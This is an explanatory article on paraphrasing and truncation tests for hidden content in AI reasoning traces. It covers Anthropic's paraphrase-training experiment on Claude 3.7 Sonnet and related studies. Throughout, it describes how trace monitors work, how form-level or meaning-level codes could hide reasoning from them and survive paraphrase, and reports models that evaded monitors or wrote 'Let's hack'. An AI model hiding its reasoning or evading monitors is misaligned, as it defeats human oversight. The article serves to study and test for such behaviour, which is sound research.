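# Paraphrasing and truncation tests for hidden content in AI reasoning traces

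## Reasoning traces and the ways their text can affect an answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before its final answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, chain of thought, scratchpad or extended thinking. On a mathematics problem, it usually resembles a person's written work, with equations, mistakes, backtracking and checks. Companies that run these models monitor the traces for signs of misbehavior, which is useful only if the model reaches its answer through the reasoning it writes down. A model could also hide information in its word choice or layout, or use the time spent writing to do a calculation that the text never mentions.

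Researchers use two kinds of test to look for hidden content in reasoning traces. In a paraphrase test, they rewrite traces without changing their meaning and measure the change in the model's accuracy. In a truncation test, they cut a trace short or delete parts of it, then make the model answer from what is left. How to interpret a fall in accuracy, or the lack of one, depends on how the model produces its traces.

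### How a model writes a trace

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. In a forward pass, the model runs a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The same loop produces both the trace and the final answer.

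Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person with a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. This person would write down intermediate results, but would also do some calculation in their head without writing it down. They might also use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

The analogy is good, but the person sees only words, whereas a model at a later position in the text can also use the internal states (the long lists of numbers inside the layers) that it computed at earlier positions. Levy and colleagues correctly point out that these stored states contain nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. Still, access to them means that a token can help in two different ways, only one of which depends on which token it is.

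### Two routes from the trace to the answer

The first route is through the sampled token. Inside the network, information moves forward along the text and up through the layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only by being output as a token and read in again as input. A serial calculation, in which each step needs the result of the previous one, therefore runs out of layers unless the model writes something down.

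Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved this for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Without a trace, the number of layers limits the number of serial steps. With T tokens of trace, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a logic circuit of T gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each square depends on the previous one. A few layers were enough when the models produced a trace, but otherwise they needed many layers or failed. If the trace has no length limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by storing the machine's memory in its tokens, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). These theorems concern what a transformer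 could compute with some setting of its weights, and don't establish whether training would find that setting.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 operations to this bound, while sampling one more token and feeding it back in allows another full pass through the model.

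The second route works even if the sampled tokens mean nothing. The model computes internal states in parallel at every extra position in the text, and later positions can use those states. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) showed this in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to, and put filler tokens (text without problem-related content, here rows of dots or a count upward from 1) between the question and the answer. The models answered more questions correctly with the filler than without it. With filler, the position that produces the answer drew less on the question and more on the filler positions, which had themselves drawn on the question. When the researchers translated the internal states at the dots into the tokens they most resembled, the first atomic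 number appeared early in the row and the second appeared later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

This pattern could be a by-product, so Brauer and colleagues also intervened. For 500 pairs of simpler questions, they copied the model's stored states at the dots from one question into its run on the other. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both runs, so their text cannot have caused the change.

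The second route does not add serial depth. Brauer and colleagues compared dots with written working on small systems of equations. With written working, each intermediate value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it out. With dots, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a single pass with no filler, but spread over more positions.

The model also has internal states at the ordinary words in a trace. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied states from single tokens of a trace into a run in which the model was told to answer immediately. For more than 99% of school arithmetic problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer, including problems where the written trace had ended in a wrong one. This measure is generous because each problem allowed one attempt for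 every token at about half of the layers. The copies that worked best came from verbs and names, and they tended to make the model write out its reasoning again. Some of them may have helped more by prompting the model to reason in words than by supplying a solution.

The cap on hidden serial work holds for ordinary transformers, but some new models have a different design. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, in which the same layers run several times before each token, and that this makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the amount of recurrence. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, argues that looping adds computation before each token just as extra layers would, and does not by itself suppress a trace. By the measure in Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a looped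 model's depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, so a model with modest looping stays close to existing models. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more difficult case, in which some looped designs let early loops at a new position use the results of late loops at previous positions. Long serial reasoning could then bypass the written tokens entirely.

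### Why the wording can drift, and why monitors care

A base model is pretrained on an enormous amount of mostly human text, which teaches it to use words roughly as people do, because that is what predicts human text. Reasoning ability then comes largely from outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model writes many traces for a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training strengthens any odd phrase or strange layout that happens to go with correct answers, and nothing in the reward pulls the wording back towards ordinary English. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models under rewards of this kind drifted away from legible English.

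Two things limit the drift. First, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has, though they add that this may change if developers scale it up a great deal. Second, reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model has sampled, so, as Redwood Research notes, it mostly explores text close to what the pretrained model would write. A hidden code is probably even harder to learn, because it earns reward only when the model both writes it and uses it later.

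Drift matters because people now use traces to monitor models. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag suspicious passages for blocking or review. These can work surprisingly well, because models that misbehave in tests have often written plainly that they were about to, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A model with a hidden code would defeat such a monitor. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, raises the concern that such a model could plan a catastrophe at length in harmless-looking text, whereas a model without a code would have to fit its plan into a single forward pass. A code is the first route to hidden content described above, and it allows long serial reasoning, while computation over meaningless tokens is also hidden but stays shallow.

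There is no sign yet that this has happened in deployed models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its Astra models could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to. It had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

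### Five hypotheses about a stretch of trace

A passage in a reasoning trace may be plain reasoning, which contributes to the final answer through what it says. For example, the model writes that 16 − 3 = 13 and then uses 13.

A reasoning trace may contain form-level encoding, in which wording, punctuation or layout carries information that a human reader does not see. The standard illustration comes from Anthropic and involves one bit of information. Suppose the model works out within a forward pass that one case of a problem is impossible. It does not write this down, but it formats its next list with bullets instead of the numbers it would have used if the case were still open. Hundreds of tokens later, the bullets lead it to skip the case. Because the bit is in the sampled tokens, later reasoning can build on it, and a paraphraser (the separate model that does the rewriting) can erase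 it by putting all lists into one format.

Meaning-level encoding lies in the text's content or the order of that content. Levy and colleagues give a toy example with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A process that needs to reach 42 can write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It could also write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, if it subtracts ten from every earlier term before each step and adds ten to the result. Any paraphraser that keeps the numbers unchanged will leave this code intact. Language models can also carry such codes in real traces, and Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that such messages can survive a faithful paraphrase. Form-level and meaning-level encoding together make up encoded reasoning.

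The stretch may also matter only for its length. This is word-independent computation, which uses only the second route, and the rows of dots are the pure case. Or the stretch may be inert text, which doesn't affect the answer, for instance because the model had already reached one. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on LessWrong, makes similar distinctions under other names. It uses "lexical steganography" and "semantic steganography" for the two kinds of code, and "hidden parallelized reasoning" for work that the text leaves out.

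The table gives the accuracy each hypothesis predicts when researchers alter the stretch. It assumes that the paraphraser is competent, that the stretch matters to the problem (except where the text is inert), and that the model has to answer without writing a replacement.

| Hypothesis | Paraphrased | Truncated | Replaced by filler tokens of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | No change | Falls | Falls |
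| Form-level encoding | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Meaning-level encoding | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Word-independent computation | No change | Falls | No change |
| Inert text | No change | No change | No change |

Plain reasoning and meaning-level encoding have identical rows, so the three tests cannot separate them even in combination, and telling them apart requires other evidence. Every other pair differs in at least one column, though no single column separates all five. Only form-level encoding predicts a fall in score after paraphrasing, and only inert text predicts no change after truncation. The opposite outcomes are much less informative because each fits four of the five. An unchanged score after paraphrasing counts only against form-level encoding whose removal makes the answer worse, and a fall after truncation rules out only inert text.

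Real tests are less clear-cut than the table. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) noted in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that a paraphraser may keep hidden information if it is capable enough to recognise it. A paraphrase can also preserve a code by changing too little or by making reversible changes. For example, if the choice between bullets and numbers encodes a bit, changing every bullet to a dash and every number to a letter preserves that bit. A rewritten trace may also lower accuracy when no code is present, simply because it is unfamiliar to the model. Filler removes the words but leaves the extra positions, so a model that has lost its plain reasoning may still do a little better with filler than with no trace at all.

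Paraphrasing only part of a trace gives a sharper prediction. If a model is halfway through a form-level code and someone paraphrases the first half, the model loses the hidden part of its progress and has to rebuild it as it continues. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reasoned that the share of unchanged answers should then stay flat or fall as the paraphrase covers more of the trace, but on most of their tasks it rose smoothly.

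## Cutting traces short and deleting parts of them

In a truncation test, the researcher lets the model write a complete reasoning trace and records its answer. The researcher then splits the trace into steps R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, usually sentences or paragraphs, and gives the model the question again with only the first k steps. The researcher adds a marker that closes the trace and an opening such as "The final answer is" for the model to complete. Repeating this for every k from 0 to n produces a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls the answer trajectory. The researcher needs A₀, the answer the model gives with no trace, to distinguish a trace whose first step led the model to its answer from a trace the model never needed.

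Researchers plot either accuracy or agreement against the share of the trace they kept. Accuracy is the share of forced answers that are correct, and agreement is the share that match the original answer, right or wrong. Shortening a trace can turn a wrong answer into a correct one, which raises accuracy but lowers agreement. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace. Accuracy hardly fell at 75%, and nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct at 25%. Some originally wrong answers also became correct, and more did so the earlier the trace was cut.

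A few studies also measure how sure the model is at each cut. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tracks the entropy of the forced answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers and low when it puts most of it on one. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B, entropy fell along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. A model that is confident halfway through may therefore have settled on a wrong answer.

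### Getting the model to stop

Closing the trace does not reliably end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the closing marker partway through the traces of four open models, at points where the model already seemed sure of its answer. The models often kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer, writing "Wait" and correcting themselves, and later wrote a second closing marker. QwQ-32B did this on an average of 34% of problems under one method of choosing the cut and 23% under another, while Qwen3-14B stayed below 3%. It happened more often when the cut removed more text. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, R1-Distill-14B never resumed reasoning after ending a trace by itself, but it did in about 40% of cases when the cut removed more than nine tenths of the trace.

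The resumed reasoning seems to have helped. When Koh and colleagues suppressed most of it by making R1-Distill-14B attend more to the inserted marker, accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where the model had resumed. In a truncation test that lets the model write freely after the cut, researchers would attribute answers that relied on this resumed reasoning to the part of the trace that survived.

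Most researchers therefore write the start of the answer themselves and leave the model room for little more than the rest of it. This prevents the model from writing out the deleted reasoning again, though it can still redo some of it within a forward pass. For example, if the last remaining line gives the number of seats and the question gives the price, the model may not need to write out the multiplication.

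Strict forcing also creates a problem for interpreting wrong answers. A trace that breaks off in the middle of an argument is unlike nearly everything in the model's training data, so a wrong answer may come from the strange format instead of the missing steps. The cue in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* makes the break less abrupt by adding a sentence, written as if by the model, that says it has enough information to answer. When the cut comes early, that sentence is false.

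### The four interventions of 2023

This form of the test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with human feedback to act as an assistant, but had no special training to reason. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks, prompted it to think step by step, and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences.

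In an intervention called early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and checked whether the answer still matched the original. They summarized each task by the area over the agreement curve, which is 0 if no cut changes the answer and 1 if every cut does. In a second intervention, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued the trace from there. The table gives the area for both interventions and the assistant's accuracy in percent.

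| Task | Area, early answering | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
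| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, writing a trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three school science tasks ranked lowest. LogiQA has the second-largest area, but the trace raised accuracy there by only one point. Since the trace changed the model's answers with little improvement, agreement alone cannot show that the model needs the content to answer correctly. Inserted mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on every task. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because the model had to sample the rest of the trace again and might have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

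Lanham and colleagues used the other two interventions to test for hidden content. In the first, a paraphraser that could not see the question reworded the opening sentences, and the assistant finished the trace. They did not paraphrase the ending because it usually states the answer, which any paraphrase would preserve. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every task. In the second, they replaced whole traces with strings of filler tokens, up to the length of the longest trace, and accuracy did not rise on any task.

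On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion did. The larger model could answer more of the questions without a trace. Answers to addition problems also changed less often as the problems became easier. A truncation score therefore depends on both the model and the difficulty of the task, and it can fall simply because the model has improved.

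Since 2023, traces have grown longer, often to dozens of paragraphs, outcome-based reinforcement learning has come to shape them, and some newer models gain accuracy from filler tokens. Researchers have also found a problem with editing the text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among invented names, built so that changing any one step implied a known different answer. When they changed the name in a step of the text, the final answer switched to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and copied in the internal states from a run with the changed name, it switched in 76.9%.

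Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model uses its steps, since a changed answer may only mean that the model re-read a transcript the edit had made inconsistent. That is plausible, but some of the gap between the results of their two methods may arise because the second is less effective at changing answers. Copying in the states for the underlying fact in the question should change the answer almost every time, but it did so in only 83% of cases.

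### One trace under both procedures

Researchers can also delete a single step and keep everything after it. This can give completely different results from truncation for the same step. In an invented problem, a hall has 14 rows of 23 seats, 37 seats are broken, and each usable seat sells for 6 euros. The model must work out how much a full house brings in, which is 1,710 euros. Suppose that when the model has to answer immediately, it repeats the latest income figure in the trace, and that if there is none, it can do one more calculation without writing it out.

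| Step | Text of the trace | Answer if the trace stops here | Answer if only this step is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First the usable seats, then the income. | wrong | 1,710 |
| 2 | 14 × 23 = 322 seats. | wrong | 1,710 |
| 3 | 322 − 37 = 285 usable seats. | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| 4 | 285 × 6 = 1,710 euros. | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| 5 | Check: 280 + 42 = 322 seats. | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| 6 | The subtraction is right too. | 1,710 | 1,710 |
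| 7 | Wait, maybe 6 euros buys two seats. | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| 8 | Then the income is 855 euros. | 855 (wrong) | 1,710 |
| 9 | That is about 61 euros a row. | 855 (wrong) | 1,710 |
| 10 | But the price is per seat, so 1,710 euros. | 1,710 | 855 (wrong) |

The model can answer correctly after the first three of the trace's ten steps, so the other 70% would look redundant in a truncation test. Steps 2 and 3 would look vital, because the model fails if the trace is cut off before either one. But deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer, because later lines already contain its result. Step 10 would look redundant under truncation, but it is the only step whose deletion makes the answer wrong, because it clears up the confusion in steps 7 to 9.

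Deleting a step from a finished trace also leaves its influence on later steps in place. The model needed 322 from step 2 to write step 3, and step 3 stays the same when step 2 is deleted afterwards. To measure what a step contributed to the later ones, a researcher would have to remove it and have the model regenerate the rest, much as Lanham and colleagues did after inserting mistakes.

Neither column of answers shows whether the trace has hidden content. Cutting the trace before step 3 hurts the answer because step 3 openly states the number 285, but the column would look the same if the model had encoded 285 in its punctuation.

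### The shortest prefix that is enough

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, ran both procedures on real traces. Four open models attempted 60 school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500 three times each, which gave 2,520 traces. For the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer, they looked for the smallest number of opening steps, k\*, from which the model could give that answer. Each forced answer had a limit of 64 tokens. They defined the redundancy of a trace of N steps as ρ = 1 − k\*/N.

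Average redundancy ranged from 61% for R1-Distill-7B on MATH-500 to 93% for QwQ-32B on GSM8K. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. Harder problems needed more steps. For DeepSeek-R1, the average k\* rose from 1.6 steps at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 19 at the hardest, where redundancy was still 59%.

These percentages probably overstate how little the reasoning matters. Zhai and colleagues start counting at one step and don't include A₀ in their definition, so a problem that the model can solve unaided is recorded as having one useful step and many redundant ones. Their search also stops at the first success, so a lucky guess at an early cut counts as sufficient even if the model would fail at the next cut, as it does at step 8 of the example above. In one of their cases, the problem is to find a +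 b, given that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b. The trace has 86 steps, and the first was enough to get the answer, 0. But a model could guess 0 from the symmetry of the problem without reasoning.

When Zhai and colleagues deleted one step at a time and told the model that a step was missing, the answer became wrong for 80 of 8,507 steps on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K. They describe this as a stricter test than truncation and a second argument for redundancy. This argument is weak because a trace with one step missing nearly always keeps its ending, which usually contains the answer. In another of their tests, the last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace was enough to recover the correct answer every time. Deleting one step should therefore rarely make the answer wrong, even if the model needed every step to reach the end of the trace.

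Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, add the missing baseline. They discard traces for problems the model answers correctly without a trace, and traces that add little confidence. For the rest, they make the model answer after every sentence and find the sentence that raises its confidence most. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to jump at a single sentence.

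Depending on the problem set, that sentence came 13–23% of the way through the traces of a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% of the way through those of gpt-oss-20b. Traces therefore still have long tails after excluding the problems the model could solve unaided, but gpt-oss-20b needed around half of its trace. The model families only partly overlap with those Zhai and colleagues used, so it is hard to tell how much the baseline changes the result.

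In a comparison that bears more directly on hidden content, Zhai and colleagues gave the same truncated traces to GPT-4o mini, an outside model, and told it to rely only on the reasoning shown. Measured redundancy dropped by 11 points for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it dropped by 57 points on one problem set and 60 on the other. Qwen3 could evidently get answers from openings that were of little use to GPT-4o mini, which is the pattern a private code would produce.

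Qwen3 may be better than GPT-4o mini at solving the problem from the question alone, which would explain the result equally well. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at continuing its own style of text. Measuring A₀ for each model would help to separate these explanations. A hidden code is the least likely, because Qwen3 usually needed only the first step of its trace, and a first step leaves little room to encode a solution that the model has not yet worked out.

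### Text written after the answer has settled

If a model has already settled on its answer, the checks and second thoughts that follow may have no effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with matched cuts in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. After each step, they used the model's internal states to measure how much probability it already gave the correct answer. They called steps confabulated when this probability had stopped changing but the written deliberation continued.

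The experiment covered eight open models and seven benchmarks, and used 2,088 traces in which confabulated steps were the only clear mismatch between the text and the internal reading. Li and colleagues cut each trace at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. For comparison, they also cut the same trace one or two steps away and at a random step. Because all three cuts are about equally abrupt and concern the same problem, the comparison largely addresses the concern about unfamiliar text.

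Cutting at the confabulated step gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than cutting at the neighboring step, and 7.8 points more often than cutting at random. The advantage over neighbors was 8 points on a logical deduction task, but it disappeared on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. On the logic benchmark PrOntoQA, cutting at the confabulated step did 4.5 points worse, though that could be chance. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the late text is padding when the answer comes early, but that on harder problems the model may still be computing.

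The positive results are weaker evidence for padding than they look. If a step does nothing, cutting the trace there should work about as well as cutting it next to that step, but no better. The gain may come from how Li and colleagues picked the step. Among the confabulated steps in a trace, they chose the one at which the model gave the correct answer its highest probability, so an answer forced there will tend to be correct.

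Their other experiment avoids most of this difficulty. In 1,733 traces, they replaced the confabulated step with an equally long piece of another trace and kept the rest of the text. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same swap at a neighboring or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The confabulated steps do appear to matter less than others, but the 2-point drop may be more striking, because it means that unrelated text could nearly always replace even a random step. PrOntoQA was again the exception, with a loss of 8.8 points at the confabulated step.

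Even if a model can do without the tail of a trace, the tail may still affect the answer when left in. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard competition problems, shifting each by at most 5. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the decisive sentence, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. When they altered half of the numbers, these shares fell to 27% and 72%.

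Heavier damage to the tail changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was using it, although Scalena and colleagues conclude that the tail has little to no influence. Their comparison is also uneven, because they removed the tail when they damaged the text before the decisive sentence, so the model had no clean copy of the numbers, but they left the whole opening intact when they damaged the text after it.

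### What exists for Claude models

Truncation tests on Claude models are scarce, and nobody seems to have published one in 2025. In Anthropic's faithfulness test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that year, researchers instead put a hint about the answer in the question and checked whether the trace mentioned using it, which some traces did not. This kind of test can detect when a trace omits a cause of the answer, but it leaves the trace whole, so it cannot show which parts the answer depends on. Outside researchers cannot easily run truncation tests on the newest Claude models, because those models show users only a summary of the trace.

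In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6. This changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions, 4.8% of the time on GSM8K, and 14.8% of the time when the task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. On the last two tasks, a single sentence by itself was enough to recover the answer about nine times in ten. Basu and Chakraborty group Claude with general-purpose models, not with those that write thinking tokens, so the sentences probably came from reasoning that Claude wrote in its reply on request rather than from extended thinking.

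Basu and Chakraborty call this kind of reasoning decorative. That may be fair for the film reviews, since Claude's accuracy was five points higher when it answered directly. But the rates are also low because the questions were easy, with several clues pointing to the same answer. When they wrote reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, removing a sentence of the reasoning changed 35% of Claude's answers, compared with 3% for reviews with a single clue.

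Basu and Chakraborty's comparison with other models is less convincing. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a sentence from the reasoning about a film review changed the answer 88% of the time, and a single sentence on its own recovered the original answer in only 1.6% of cases. With only two possible answers, guessing would recover it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini's replies often contained no answer that could be scored. They also report that more than 90% of steps were necessary for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K. On the same benchmark, Zhai and colleagues found no necessary steps among 698 by DeepSeek-R1 itself, and 4% for a smaller distilled model. A gap that large probably comes from details of the procedure rather than differences between the models.

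Unusable replies would make the count of changed answers too high, so they cannot explain Claude's low rates. Those rates do not rule out a code in Claude's traces, because information that the model repeats or spreads redundantly over several sentences would survive deleting any one of them. If the code depends on the wording, paraphrasing the whole trace would remove every copy at once.

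## Training a Claude base model on paraphrased reasoning

The most direct way to paraphrase a whole trace is to do it while the model is writing. The model writes a paragraph, a paraphraser rewrites it, and the model continues from the rewritten version. This should erase any information encoded in the form of the text before the model can read it back.

Fabien Roger, who wrote the 2023 paper on hidden reasoning with Greenblatt, considered this design for the experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, but set it aside. In an exploratory run, Roger asked the model to break its thoughts into blocks, as block-by-block paraphrasing would require, but did not paraphrase them. Pass@1 accuracy still fell by 7% on MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model gets right when researchers sample one answer per problem.

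A loss of that size from formatting alone could easily hide the effect of losing a code. Researchers could correct for this loss by comparing paraphrased blocks with untouched ones, but only the paraphrased ones would be in an unfamiliar style, which Roger thought could be very distracting.

### Training two copies of the base model

Roger instead paraphrased finished traces and used them as training data. The traces came from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version saved before training was complete. Roger collected 10,000 traces that had led to correct answers on math problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite them.

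Roger then fine-tuned two copies of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, which means continuing their training on a smaller set of chosen examples. One copy was trained on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases, both with the final answers included. Each copy then attempted MATH problems, with 1,500 samples in all and a grader that accepted only exact matches. During this test, each copy wrote its whole trace without the paraphraser.

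The base model has not been through the reinforcement learning in which a code might have developed, so it has to learn the checkpoint's way of reasoning from the examples. If the checkpoint got its answers partly through a code in the wording, the paraphrases would keep only the readable part of its method, and the copy trained on them should solve fewer problems than the copy trained on the original reasoning. If the readable part was enough, the two copies should do about equally well. The design also avoids most of the distraction problem, because each copy writes in the style it was trained on, without interruption.

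Reversible changes would leave a code for the new copy to learn, so Roger standardized the style and added randomness. The prompt contained rules on wording and format, and the paraphraser ran at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the prompt adapted for text other than math. The paraphraser may not add, remove, shorten or reorder steps, and must keep even dead ends and useless steps. It must also use stock phrases, such as "doing X" to announce an action and "this is wrong" or "this doesn't work" to change course. Roger's published paraphrases often use the same phrases, so the original prompt probably had very similar rules.

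A model rewriting a long text may start to summarize it. Roger therefore discarded any trace whose paraphrase was 25% shorter or longer than the original, about 10% of traces. Roger removed both versions of each of these traces so that the two copies of the model still learned from the same problems.

### Results and variants

The copy trained on paraphrases scored very close to the copy trained on the original traces. The gap was about 1.4 percentage points, as implied by a bound on hidden reasoning that Roger later derived from it; Anthropic shows the two accuracies only in a chart. Roger put the standard error of each score at about one point, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Reasoning in a trace raised accuracy by more than 50 points over answering without one. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning does not play a significant role in this checkpoint's performance on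 MATH.

In one variant, Roger used a slightly different prompt and cut each trace into several chunks before paraphrasing. These paraphrases were less consistent in style, and copies trained on them did slightly worse. The post on Anthropic's site adds that this was especially true of small models, but when a reader questioned the claim, Roger replied that it was based on earlier results and promised to correct it. Roger still thought the drop was real because it appeared with several base models. It may be slightly larger than the chart shows, because Roger did not apply the length filter to the chunked paraphrases.

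This is the only variant that points towards hidden content. One reader argued that a paraphraser given the whole trace can reword it consistently and so preserve its patterns in a new form, while paraphrasing in chunks is more likely to break them. If so, the chunked version is the better test, and even a slight drop is a reason for some concern. However, an inconsistent style is also harder for a base model to learn, and some paraphrases may have lost steps because there was no length filter. These explanations seem more likely than a hidden code, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

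Roger also repeated the comparison with four weaker base models, labeled XL, L, M and S. All four did much worse than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, and paraphrasing the traces made little difference to any of them. These repeats add only limited evidence against a hidden code, because a model that struggles to learn the readable reasoning might also fail to learn a subtle code, and paraphrasing would then make little difference even if the original traces contained one.

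Anwar and colleagues raise the same objection to the main result. Even a strong base model may not learn a code from a limited number of examples, in which case neither copy would have it. One way to check is to compare the copy trained on original traces with the checkpoint that wrote them. If the copy does nearly as well, it either learned the code or did not need one. If it does much worse, it may have failed to learn some part of the checkpoint's method.

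Deleting words at random is a cruder way to damage a code. Roger tried this only with base model L, training it on the shortened traces. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. Roger considers this ambiguous because a base model has trouble imitating text with many missing words well enough to keep its accuracy. The comparison with paraphrases is more informative: deleting words from them reduced accuracy about as much as deleting words from the originals. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the paraphrases had already lost, the deletions should have reduced accuracy more for the originals.

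Finally, Roger trained models to answer after an empty trace, or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both kinds of model did poorly, and for base model L, counting was no better than answering directly. The grader for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet version with an empty trace was slightly more lenient than the others, so the chart, if anything, slightly understates the trace's benefit. These results count against two of the five hypotheses, inert text and word-independent computation, as explanations for most of that benefit. The evidence from counting is weaker for newer models, because Brauer and colleagues found that some of them gain from filler tokens.

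### One trace before and after paraphrasing

Anthropic published excerpts from a few traces next to their paraphrases. One problem is to find the cosecant of 330°, which is 1 divided by the sine of 330°. The sine is −½, so the answer is −2. The checkpoint reaches this answer almost immediately. It then checks the sign and the division, gets −2 both times, and starts over.

The paraphraser kept the equations and their order. It replaced "I" with "let's" or "we" and put labels such as "Doing substitution" before calculations. These changes would probably destroy a code based on pronouns or sentence openings. But the paraphraser also kept all the unnecessary checks, as intended, so anything the checkpoint conveyed through the number or order of its checks would remain. The table shows the most important wording changes.

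| Point in the trace | Original | Paraphrased as a whole | Paraphrased in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the sine of 30° | "I know that" it is ½ | It is "about" ½ | It is ½ |
| After the first −2 | "Actually, let me double-check this." | "Let's verify this result." | "Let's verify this result." |
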